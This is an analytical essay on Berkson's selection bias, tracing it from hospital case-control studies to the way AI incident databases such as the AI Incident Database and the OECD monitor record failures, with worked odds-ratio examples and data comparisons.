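A calculation like Berkson's starts with a hypothetical population of 10,000,000 in which 1% of people have diabetes, 3% have gallbladder disease and 10% have poor eyesight, and the three conditions are unrelated. Diabetes leads to hospital admission for 5% of people who have it, gallbladder disease for 15% and poor eyesight for 20%. Each condition acts independently, and nothing else leads to admission. An investigator wants to know whether gallbladder disease is unusually common in diabetics, and uses eye patients without diabetes as controls.

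| | In the population | In hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, with gallbladder disease | 3,000 | 626 |
| Diabetes, without gallbladder disease | 97,000 | 6,693 |
| Eye controls, with gallbladder disease | 29,700 | 9,504 |
| Eye controls, without gallbladder disease | 960,300 | 192,060 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 1.89 |

Gallbladder disease affects 3% of both diabetics and eye patients in the population, but 8.6% of the diabetics and 4.7% of the eye patients in the hospital. The disease raises the chance of admission in both groups, but it does so proportionally more for diabetics because few of them would otherwise be in hospital. A doctor who relied on the hospital figures might start treating the gallbladder to prevent diabetes.

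The choice of controls can reverse the error. With the same diseases and admission rates, comparing the diabetics with every other patient in the same hospital gives an odds ratio of 0.36 instead of 1.89. This control group includes about 40,000 people who are there only because of gallbladder disease, just as Pearl's controls included people who were there only because of tuberculosis.

Two independent diseases become negatively correlated inside a hospital. *Beyond Berkson* (2025) examines when adding a third disease can turn that correlation positive without a change of controls. The third disease cannot do this if it is independent of each of the other two and of having at least one of them. The invented population meets that condition, so the correlation across all its patients stays negative and becomes positive only when the investigator picks eye patients as controls.

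In a passage that Sackett quotes, Berkson saw no ready way to correct the spurious correlation in hospital samples without data that "would themselves answer the primary question". Finding the admission rates for all four combinations of two diseases requires a survey of the population, and that survey would already show whether the diseases are associated.

### A household survey measures the error

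No one demonstrated the bias in real data for about thirty years. In 1978, Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues did so in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, using household surveys that asked random samples of the general population about their illnesses and recent hospital stays. They could therefore calculate one odds ratio for everyone surveyed and another for those who had recently been in hospital.

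Sackett, one of the researchers, tabulates two pairs of conditions. The first pair is respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement ("joint disease" in the table). The last column gives the share of people in each row who had been in hospital in the previous six months.

| | All people | Recently in hospital | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17 | 5 | 29.4% |
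| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7.2% |
| Joint disease only | 184 | 18 | 9.8% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9.2% |
| Total | 2,784 | 257 | 9.2% |
| Odds ratio | 1.06 | 4.06 | |

The two diseases are almost unrelated in the population but strongly associated among the hospital patients. Using admission rates as the recording probabilities gives a recording ratio of R = (0.294 × 0.092) / (0.072 × 0.098), or about 3.8. Multiplying the population odds ratio of 1.06 by R gives the hospital odds ratio of 4.06.

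People with only joint disease had almost the same hospital admission rate as people with neither disease, and the rate for people with only respiratory disease was slightly lower. But people with both diseases had about three times the ordinary rate. Someone who had checked each disease separately would have found no sign of selective admission and might have concluded that the hospital sample was safe to use.

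In the second pair, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the error is in the opposite direction. The odds ratio is 1.89 in the population and 0.37 among the hospital patients. Of the 13 people with both conditions, one (7.7%) had been in hospital, compared with 15.4% of those with allergic or metabolic disease alone (21 of 136), 21.3% of those with fatigue alone (27 of 127) and 8.3% of those with neither (208 of 2,508). R is therefore about 0.19, low enough to turn a positive association into a negative one.

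These numbers are fragile, because the hospital odds ratios depend on a group of five people in one case and on a single person in the other. The usual approximate 95% confidence intervals, which are rough with so few people, are wide:

| | Population odds ratio | Hospital odds ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory and joint disease | 1.06 (0.63 to 1.8) | 4.06 (1.3 to 12) | 3.8 (1.4 to 10) |
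| Fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease | 1.89 (1.04 to 3.4) | 0.37 (0.05 to 2.8) | 0.19 (0.03 to 1.4) |

For respiratory and joint disease, the interval for R excludes 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation for this pair taken alone. But if two of the five people with both diseases had not been admitted, the hospital odds ratio would have been 2.4. The interval for the other pair includes 1, so admission may not have distorted that association. One more admission among the 13 people with both conditions would have doubled the hospital odds ratio to 0.73.

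Sackett took these two examples from an analysis of several diseases, and authors tend to choose examples that illustrate their point. The tables show that admission can distort an association in either direction. They do not show how large the error usually is, and they would exaggerate it if these were the most striking pairs from a longer list.

### When a factor prompts the search for disease

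In the 1970s, researchers reported that women who took oestrogens after the menopause were far more likely to have cancer of the endometrium, the lining of the womb. Horwitz and Feinstein suspected that the drug was revealing tumours as well as, or instead of, causing them. Oestrogens can make a woman bleed, bleeding leads a doctor to examine the womb, and the examination may find a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Sackett calls this unmasking or detection signal bias.

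They tested the idea with two sets of patients at one institution. The first came from a tumour registry. The second came from a registry of women who had all had a hysterectomy or a dilatation and curettage, in which a doctor scrapes tissue from the womb, so doctors had examined the womb in cases and controls alike. Sackett gives the counts:

| | Tumour registry | Procedure registry |
|---|---|---|
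| Women with the cancer who had used oestrogens | 45 of 117 | 59 of 148 |
| Controls who had used oestrogens | 7 of 117 | 42 of 148 |
| Odds ratio | 9.8 | 1.7 |

Oestrogen use was nearly the same among the women with cancer in both registries, at 38% and 40%. The odds ratios differ almost entirely because 6% of the controls had used oestrogens in one registry and 28% in the other. The dispute was therefore about which controls better represented women without the cancer.

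If Horwitz and Feinstein were right, the tumour registry contained too many oestrogen users with cancer, because the drug had led doctors to find their tumours. Oestrogen users were also more likely to have stage I cancer (79%, against 58% of the others), as one would expect if doctors were finding their tumours earlier. But if oestrogens cause harmless bleeding, and bleeding leads to the procedure, then the controls in the procedure registry include women who were there because they took oestrogens. That would lower the odds ratio, much as Pearl's controls did. Sackett raised a similar worry, that such controls might be too closely matched to the cases, and left the question open.

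The estimates differ by a factor of about six. Unmasking alone would explain this only if oestrogen use made doctors about six times as likely to find an existing cancer. The controls alone would explain it only if oestrogen use made a woman without cancer about six times as likely to have the procedure. The counts are not enough to separate these explanations, and both may have contributed. Doctors now accept that oestrogen taken without a progestogen causes endometrial cancer, so the lower estimate did not show that the drug was safe. Requiring everyone in the sample to have had the same test removed the error from unmasking but probably introduced one from the controls.

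The same can happen with AI failures. If a company reviews long conversations more closely than short ones, it will find more failures in the long ones, including mild failures that it would have missed in short ones.

### Patient records and COVID-19

Researchers now often reuse whole archives of electronic patient records instead of recruiting patients. In *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023) illustrate the danger with a hypothetical class of medical students looking for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Half the class reads 10,000 randomly chosen charts and finds no link (risk ratio 1.0). The other half reads only the 1,427 charts from the rheumatology clinic and finds a risk ratio of 0.11. Both diseases are reasons to visit that clinic, so gout appears to protect against rheumatoid arthritis among its patients.

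The students could search all the charts and still select mostly clinic patients if they count gout only when a doctor has confirmed it by drawing fluid from a joint. Rheumatologists perform this test more often than family doctors do. A rule that looks like a quality standard, such as accepting only well-documented cases, can therefore bring back the selection an analyst was trying to avoid.

The COVID-19 pandemic made the issue urgent because many early studies covered only people who had been tested or admitted to hospital, a problem Griffith and colleagues drew attention to in 2020. Suppose that infected health workers and other infected people are equally likely to become seriously ill, but that tests are scarce and health workers can get them more easily. Among infected people who are not health workers, 60% of those who are seriously ill and 5% of the rest get tested. Among infected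 health workers, the figures are 80% and 50%. Then R is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.6), or 0.13. Health workers in the tested sample would seem much less likely to become seriously ill than other people, because many of them were tested with mild symptoms that would not have qualified others for a test.

Studies of admitted patients can make a vaccine look worse than it is. Suppose that infection puts 20% of unvaccinated frail people in hospital and 8% of vaccinated ones, compared with 5% and 0.5% of robust people. The vaccine then prevents 60% of admissions among frail people and 90% among robust people. Even if vaccination and frailty are unrelated among infected people, the odds ratio between them is 4 among admitted patients. Vaccinated patients may therefore die more often than unvaccinated ones because a larger share of them were frail.

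If frailty is the only reason for the difference, and the researchers have measured it well, they can correct for it by comparing frail patients with other frail patients and robust patients with other robust ones. But when the factor and the outcome under study both directly affect who enters the sample, Weiskopf and colleagues regard the error as fatal, because no later adjustment will remove it.

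### Has the bias mattered much in practice?

Some epidemiologists think Berkson's bias is more a theoretical danger than a real one. Sartwell wrote in a 1974 review of case-control studies that its "practical importance" had yet to be established, as Sackett reports. Forty years later, Snoep and colleagues held in a commentary that it had had little effect on published epidemiology. Westreich and Daniel (2014), in *Berkson's fallacy and missing data*, welcomed the commentary and used it to discuss how causal diagrams represent missing data.

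Many epidemiological studies ask whether a factor such as diet or occupation is linked to a disease, and these factors seldom put anyone in hospital directly. Walter (1980), in *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, shows that the bias may be negligible when the risk factor does not directly cause hospitalisation. R is then 1, as it is for any factor that does not affect recording. Weiskopf and colleagues note that case-control studies rely on this when they deliberately collect many more cases than a random sample would contain.

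Careful recruitment can prevent a spurious association even when the risk factor does send people to hospital. In the calculation on gallbladder disease, the investigator could count only diabetics admitted for diabetes and eye patients admitted for their eyes, so that gallbladder disease played no part in their admission. Gallbladder disease is then present in 150 of 5,000 diabetics and 5,940 of 198,000 eye patients, which is 3% of each group, so the odds ratio is exactly 1. Researchers can often apply this rule because hospitals usually record the reason for admission.

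Walter also finds that the bias may be negligible if the case and control groups are mutually exclusive. If this means only that no patient has both diagnoses, the bias may not be negligible. If diabetes and poor eyesight never occurred in the same person, the hospital odds ratio in the example would rise from 1.89 to 2.4, because gallbladder disease would still bring some of the patients to the hospital.

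Too much fear of the bias also does harm. According to Lilienfeld, Berkson's demonstration and the criticism of Pearl discouraged studies of hospital patients, and reviewers usually criticised the few that were done. Some of those studies correctly linked smoking to lung cancer. Confidence returned only after 1951, when Cornfield showed that under certain conditions a comparison of cases and controls can estimate how much a factor multiplies the risk of disease.

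A few published results may still contain the error. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a 2003 hospital study that found very little association between smoking and bladder cancer, although smoking is a known cause. The researchers noticed that smoking was much more common among both the cases and the controls than in the general population. If smoking had helped put the controls in hospital by causing other diseases, they would have smoked more than people without bladder cancer generally do. This explanation is plausible but not confirmed by measurement, and a few such cases do not refute the view of Snoep and colleagues.

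The reassurance applies to studies in which researchers chose the cases and controls with the danger in mind. It applies less well when researchers use existing archives as they are. Weiskopf and colleagues argue that, in American patient records, most clinical questions involve a factor and an outcome that both lead people to seek care.

### Do AI incident records meet the conditions for safety?

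AI incident databases resemble those archives more than they resemble a well-designed case-control study, and they meet the conditions for safety only in part.

Some factors probably have no direct effect on whether a failure gets recorded. For example, a journalist is unlikely to know which data centre handled a conversation, so the data centre should not influence the decision to write about it. But the article will then omit the data centre, so no one can code it from the record. The factors an analyst can code from news reports, such as a victim's age or the length of a conversation, are mostly ones the journalist knew about and may have found interesting. Company logs could supply the missing factors, though these factors could still affect recording indirectly if they made the harm more severe.

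Hospital studies can recruit patients by their reason for admission, but AI incident records have no ready equivalent. The AI Incident Database does not record which feature of an event led the first reporter to cover it, and often there is no single reason. A patient with diabetes and a diseased gallbladder may come to hospital for only one of them, whereas a journalist may write about a case because it combines a child user with a conversation that lasted for months.

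Very complete coverage would also limit the error. If a database captured between 90% and 100% of the failures in every group, R would stay between 0.81 and 1.23, however the factors combined. Cancer registries in some countries may come close to this. The AI Incident Database falls far short, with 14 records against the millions of harmful conversations about suicide that Mengesha and colleagues estimated, so its coverage sets no useful limit on R.

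The last protection is to use controls whose presence in the sample is unrelated to the factor being studied. An incident database contains only failures, so its controls must be other failures. Suppose an analyst tests whether long conversations make chatbots more likely to encourage self-harm by comparing the self-harm records with all other chatbot records. If many of the other records concern users who became delusional over weeks of constant conversation, long conversations will be common among the controls because they helped put those cases in the database. Long conversations could then appear to protect users from self-harm, as tuberculosis appeared to protect Pearl's patients from cancer.

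## Which AI failures get recorded?

Patients enter a hospital's files in a single step, admission. An AI failure has to get through six, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel:

1. Detection: the harm happens, and someone could notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives.
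4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

They expect sudden, dramatic harm to a vocal, well-resourced English speaker to be recorded most often, and slow, diffuse harm to marginalised people least often. This is their judgement, and they give no measured rates.

They add that the biases at these steps "compound multiplicatively". This holds for steps in sequence, because the recording probability is the chance of passing the first step, times the chance of passing the second for failures that passed the first, and so on. R is therefore also a product, with one recording ratio for each step. If sudden harm matters only for detection and a lawsuit only for disclosure, their effects multiply and R is 1, unless some unmeasured feature such as severity matters at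 both steps. But the effects of two factors at the same step need not multiply, because each factor may provide a separate way to pass it, or they may work only together. If the effects of every pair of factors did multiply, R would always be 1 and selective recording would never distort an odds ratio.

### From a harm to a surviving record

Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night for three months, the chatbot encourages self-harm, and the teenager ends up in hospital. (The case and the percentages that follow are invented.)

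The hospital visit is sudden, so parents and doctors will almost certainly notice the harm. If the teenager had slowly withdrawn from friends instead, a parent at home might have noticed, but an adult living alone might have had nobody to notice. Suppose people detect 20% of slow harms to those who live alone and 60% to those who live with family, compared with 95% and 97% of sudden harms. R for this filter is then 0.34, because living with family can add very little to detection when the harm is sudden.

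Next, someone has to connect the harm with the chatbot. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can see what hit them, but the teenager's parents may know nothing about the app until they read the messages. They need access to the phone and a conversation long enough to reveal a pattern. Either one helps little without the other, so this filter favours cases with both. Parents can probably get into a child's phone more easily than relatives can get into an adult's, which would make youth and long conversations appear together more often among recorded failures than among all failures.

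Many harms are never recorded. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The harm is thinly spread, no single claimant has the resources to pursue it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

The messages must also still exist. If the only copy is on the company's server, neither the user nor the company can have deleted it. Suppose some users delete half their chats, and some services have purged 80% of theirs by the time anyone looks. A chat that faces both risks survives 10% of the time (50% of 20%). The effects multiply, so R is 1.

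### Logs kept after a flag or a complaint

A company's private logs can include failures that no journalist heard about. But if the company keeps a conversation only when an automatic check flags it or a user complains, the logs are selected in the same way as Berkson's hospital patients, who could be admitted for either of two diseases.

Suppose the check is more likely to flag long conversations because they contain more messages that could trigger it. Suppose also that adults are more likely than children to complain, and that the two routes work independently. The table shows the chance that the company keeps the log of a failure.

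| | Check flags it | User complains | Log kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, under 18 | 40% | 2% | 41.2% |
| Long, 18 or over | 40% | 20% | 52.0% |
| Short, under 18 | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Short, 18 or over | 5% | 20% | 24.0% |

If age and conversation length are unrelated among all failures, the odds ratio between youth and long conversations in these logs is 2.8. Adults' short conversations enter the logs through complaints, but children's short conversations rarely enter them. The rule for keeping logs creates the entire pattern, though an analyst might conclude from it that long conversations are especially dangerous for children.

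Published figures from company data also depend on what the company looked for. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of harmful conversations about suicide partly on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That figure leaves out users who only hint at such plans. They took the share of bad responses from OpenAI's results on "challenging" conversations, which are probably harder than average, so their estimate of 4 million failures in 2025 may well be too high, though even a hundredth of it would be 40,000 failures.

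### From a private record to a public report

The teenager's parents now have the messages, but they still have to tell someone who will make the case public. The OECD starts from press reports because many other incidents are not publicly disclosed, as it explains in *AI Incidents*. Even a legal duty to inform a regulator does not necessarily make a case public.

A lawsuit makes disclosure more likely because court filings are usually public, while a confidential settlement makes it less likely because the family has to keep quiet. If the parents settle before suing, the case may never become public, but if they settle after suing, the complaint is already public. Suppose the chance of disclosure is 10% with neither a lawsuit nor a confidential settlement, 1% with only the settlement, 80% with only the lawsuit and 76% with both. R is then 9.5, and lawsuits and confidential settlements would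 seem to go together far more often among disclosed cases than they do among all cases.

The effect of a company's fame is harder to predict. A newspaper might run a story if the company is famous or if the victim can be named and pictured, which would make the two factors negatively associated among published cases. If editors want both before running a story, the association would be positive. Both practices are plausible, and newspapers may differ.

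### How the AI Incident Database collects cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports. In spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors told the editors that they submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts, searches or machine translation. By mid-November the database's front page showed Incident 1828. Editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates, so the total is probably around 1,800.

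Submissions were already concentrated two years earlier. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted who had submitted the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Four named people had submitted 320 of them, or 49%. The eight most common sources of reports were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143. Together they supplied roughly a fifth of all reports, so the database depended much more on a few submitters than on a few newspapers.

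One contributor's interests can shape the patterns in the database. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), the editor Daniel Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to search the local press and work backwards. He found incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. He warns that such clusters of incidents partly reflect what he researched and should not be read as measures of how often harm occurs.

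The search clearly affected the next batch of records. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 concern Kosovo. Atherton put 14 of those 15 in his group for political influence operations, compared with 11 of the other 107, which gives an odds ratio of about 122. Some of this association may be real, since Kosovo was holding elections. But the search began with election videos, so it favoured incidents that involved both Kosovo and politics, and we can't tell from the records how much of the association it created.

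The database also makes such patterns easy to find, because its page for each company, group or system lists the others that appear in the same incidents. Atherton and McGregor caution that a shared incident does not imply a partnership or any other direct relationship.

The range of sources has since widened. Reports added in mid-November 2026 included notices from a New York medical school, Slovenia's medical chamber and a Japanese city whose self-driving bus had hit a wall. This improves coverage, but it also changes which failures get recorded, so an analyst who pools all years is mixing cases that were selected in different ways.

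### How the OECD monitor collects cases

The OECD monitor collects its data mostly with software. A commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the articles. If an event's articles get different labels, the event gets the most common one.

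Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in spring 2026. By early December, the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in total. The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of new entries a day, and the growth since spring implies an average of 20 to 30.

The monitor's sources span more of the world's press than the newspapers that dominated the AI Incident Database in 2024. Of eight entries dated 5 December 2026, four concerned South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam or China. This should reduce the effect of language on which events get recorded, though an event still has to make the news somewhere.

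Repeated coverage can instead create duplicate entries in the monitor. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. If newspapers report the teenager's case in March and the parents' lawsuit in September, the monitor may record the case twice. It also compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, but this does not catch every duplicate. On 4 December 2026, two entries covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, attributed to fears that AI could break its cryptography.

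Duplicate entries distort an odds ratio in the same way as uneven recording, with r as the average number of entries per failure. Suppose a failure averages one entry if it involves neither a lawsuit nor a famous company, two if it involves only one of these, and six if it involves both, because reporters cover every hearing. R is then 6 × 1 / (2 × 2) = 1.5, even though the monitor has recorded every failure.

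A database can have more entries on a topic without covering it more completely, because repeated and general coverage can make up most of them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for self-harm cases and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general. The much smaller AI Incident Database had 12 matches, which comprised six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts.

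### Whether the case fits the definition

The teenager's case would pass the last filter in both databases because a person was harmed. Mengesha and colleagues estimated millions of bad responses, most of which would probably fail that filter in the AI Incident Database because its editors usually require a consequence. Part of the gap between those estimates and the records therefore comes from the definition of an incident rather than a lack of press coverage.

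The rule for near harms also creates an association, because it requires a rescue from outside the system. A dangerous conversation with a chatbot counts as an incident if the safeguard fails and a parent steps in, but not if the safeguard ends the conversation. Failed safeguards and watchful parents will therefore appear together among recorded near harms.

The OECD's hazard category includes public warnings about AI. Five of the eight entries dated 5 December were hazards, including warnings from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A warning makes the news largely because of who gives it, so an analyst who pools hazards with incidents is partly studying which prominent people speak about which risks.

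### What the news passes over

Records of AI failures that rely on press reports change as journalists' interests change. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a post by three students on the AI Incident Database's blog, grouped the database's press reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. By 2019 attention had moved from robot mishaps towards systems with broader social effects, such as predictive policing, and in 2023 reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged. The students attribute a dip in 2022 to limits in data collection, not to fewer incidents. They had no independent count of robot accidents, so they could not tell whether robots had become safer or reporters had lost interest in them.

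The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that the share of coverage is growing for some themes, shrinking for others and fluctuating for the rest. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge of stories about deepfakes lowers the share of every other theme, even if the press covers those themes as much as before. A declining share therefore does not show that journalists are ignoring a risk, let alone that the risk is falling.

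The total also follows the volume of AI news. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a talk about the OECD monitor, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. By December that share had fallen, according to the monitor's page. Neither comparison divides incidents by the amount of AI use, so neither gives a failure rate.

Recorded incidents are also unevenly distributed across countries. Agarwal and Nene found that 424 of the 905 incidents in the AIAAIC repository were listed under the United States and 21 under India. Some of the gap exists because American companies run many of the best-known systems. But India has about four times as many people, and differences in use alone seem unlikely to explain a ratio of twenty to one.

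Press coverage can affect both which harms to workers enter incident databases and how analysts code them. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 American incidents in the OECD monitor from January 2023 to August 2024 with workers tagged as affected. He identified 57 labour incidents among 721 in the AI Incident Database. The two figures are not comparable, because 35% of the OECD entries were future threats and Ledford excluded speculative harms from the second count. He notes that the OECD's worker incidents cluster in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage, and warns that such sectors may be overrepresented. This is a reasonable suspicion, but he could not confirm it because he had no measure of how much harm workers in each sector suffered.

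Ledford found the 57 incidents by searching news reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", then reading the matches. The incidents that matched had about nine reports each, compared with about four for the rest. Labour stories may attract more coverage, but an incident with more articles is also more likely to have one that mentions work. Famous companies also attract more articles, so fame and harm to workers could appear linked simply because there is more text to search.

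## Has the distortion been measured in AI incident data?

No published study appears to have measured R, the recording ratio, for an AI incident database. To measure it, researchers would have to code the same two factors for the recorded failures and for a fuller list that includes the unrecorded ones. Most studies only mention selective coverage as a limitation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that American listed companies disclose to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Jiao and colleagues did not code how each child-related incident they studied came to light, so their data cannot show whether lawsuits and news reports reveal different kinds of cases.

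A few researchers have compared the number of records with an outside measure of failures. These comparisons test counts and trends, not associations between pairs of factors.

### Self-driving cars in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the number of miles the cars drove themselves each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the press. The paper reports that the two series overlap for 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

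The press series had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the official one had up to 22 collisions a month. The two were only weakly correlated (0.123). Slow reporting does not explain this. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the press series by up to six months in either direction, the correlation never rose above 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

They also sorted the months of each series into six risk phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

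The official and press counts moved in opposite directions after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the official data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The press count rose slightly over the next six months, though the rise was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a spike in coverage.

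### Why the correlation would be low anyway

Abraham and colleagues conclude that one cannot recover the official pattern from press records alone. That is true of the series they used, but the correlation would have been low even if the press had covered California's collisions evenly.

The press series covers 75 incidents from several jurisdictions, going back to 2014. They include Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but not all are collisions. One concerns the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another concerns allegations in 2021 that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Abraham and colleagues did not exclude Teslas and focus on California until a later exercise, in which they read the records as a panel of experts might.

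The series also contains very few incidents. Suppose California averages 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and the database records a random 7% of them. Recording is then even, but the expected correlation is only about 0.40, because chance causes most of the variation in the monthly record count when it averages less than one. If half the press incidents are not California collisions, the expected correlation drops to about 0.21. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.33, so it is compatible with even recording of California's collisions in a small and mixed series.

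The phase comparison has a similar problem. The press series had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The official series was never in that phase, so the two series could not agree in those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the press incidents by California's official mileage for the four years from December 2020. There were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles, and the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. They infer that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a monthly rise of about 0.019. They also acknowledge that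 the incidents come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage covers only California.

Better data suggest that the rate of crashes did fall. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crash reports in federal data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars covered 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but the true figure would have to be below about 109 million miles for the rate not to have fallen.

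### Why trends cannot reveal R

Monthly totals can show whether a database records a steady share of failures over time, but not whether that share varies with the combination of risk factors present.

Suppose a database records 1% of collisions in quiet months and 10% in the months after a famous crash, regardless of the collisions' characteristics. The press and official series would diverge, but within any month the expected odds ratio between, say, darkness and pedestrian involvement would be correct.

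The reverse can also happen. In the earlier example where only the combination of two factors was news, the database recorded 1.37% of all failures. If that rule and the mix of failures stayed the same every month, the number of records would closely follow the number of failures, but the odds ratio among the records would still be 5 instead of 1.

Abraham and colleagues came closer to measuring a cause of selective recording in a study of 296 deepfake incidents. They used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for its use, and Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% fewer to about four times as many. People may also search for deepfakes more often when there are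 more of them, so even a precise estimate would not isolate the effect of attention on recording.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The gap between recorded and actual failures is much larger for chatbots. The table gives Mengesha and colleagues' figures on American users who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
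| Individual cases among those records | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The estimates rest on these assumptions:

- The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew in a straight line between known values of 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
- About 18% of users were American throughout.
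- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%, matched its share of users.
- OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users, published in October 2025, held for every chatbot throughout both years.
- Each of these users had one relevant conversation a week.
- Chatbots failed in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates come from OpenAI's results for its own models on difficult conversations, and the estimate applies them to all companies and to ordinary conversations.

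The 60% failure rate matters most, because the assumptions imply that about four-fifths of the failing conversations in 2025 took place before August. It is also uncertain, because OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative improvements, and gave none for the pre-GPT-4o models that ChatGPT was still using in early 2024.

The assumption about other companies matters less for the trend. If their chatbots had not improved after July 2025, the 2025 total would be about 5.1 million instead of 4 million. The share of conversations that failed would be 43% instead of a third, which is still below the 60% assumed for 2024.

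Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation that allowed for errors of a factor of two in their estimates of failing conversations and a factor of 1.5 in their estimates of relevant conversations. It gave a weight of 59% to the failure rate falling as use grew, 10% to it rising, and 32% to no clear answer. They chose the margins of error by judgement, so these weights are only a rough guide.

The estimates do not show that the share of failing conversations recorded in the database changed between the two years. If that share had stayed the same, at least six of the eight individual cases would still fall in 2025 by chance about 37% of the time.

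The estimates also cannot show whether youth and long conversations are linked, because Mengesha and colleagues did not distinguish conversations by the user's age or estimate how many of the failing ones were long.

They could not estimate even the trend for some other harms. For example, they gave no estimate for wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, partly because nobody systematically counts the searches by state and local police, who do most of this work.

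### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of reported problems with medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. Because manufacturers must report, the database might cover problems more evenly than the press does.

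The reports are heavily concentrated in a few devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories hold only 82%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for just 36 devices, 5.2% of the devices it covered.

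Babic and colleagues caution that the two products may not be especially unsafe, because their manufacturers may report problems more diligently. Analysts cannot tell from the reports without knowing how much each product was used. Many reports also lack details needed to code risk factors. The location of the event is missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%.

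Even a detailed report may not show that the AI failed. In one case, a heart analysis missed a problem that doctors found later, and the manufacturer reported an injury. The manufacturer investigated and blamed a human analyst's mistake, not the software.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched for 903 AI devices in the American database and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and noted which had been recalled.

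| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 |
| American reports only | 36 | 6 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
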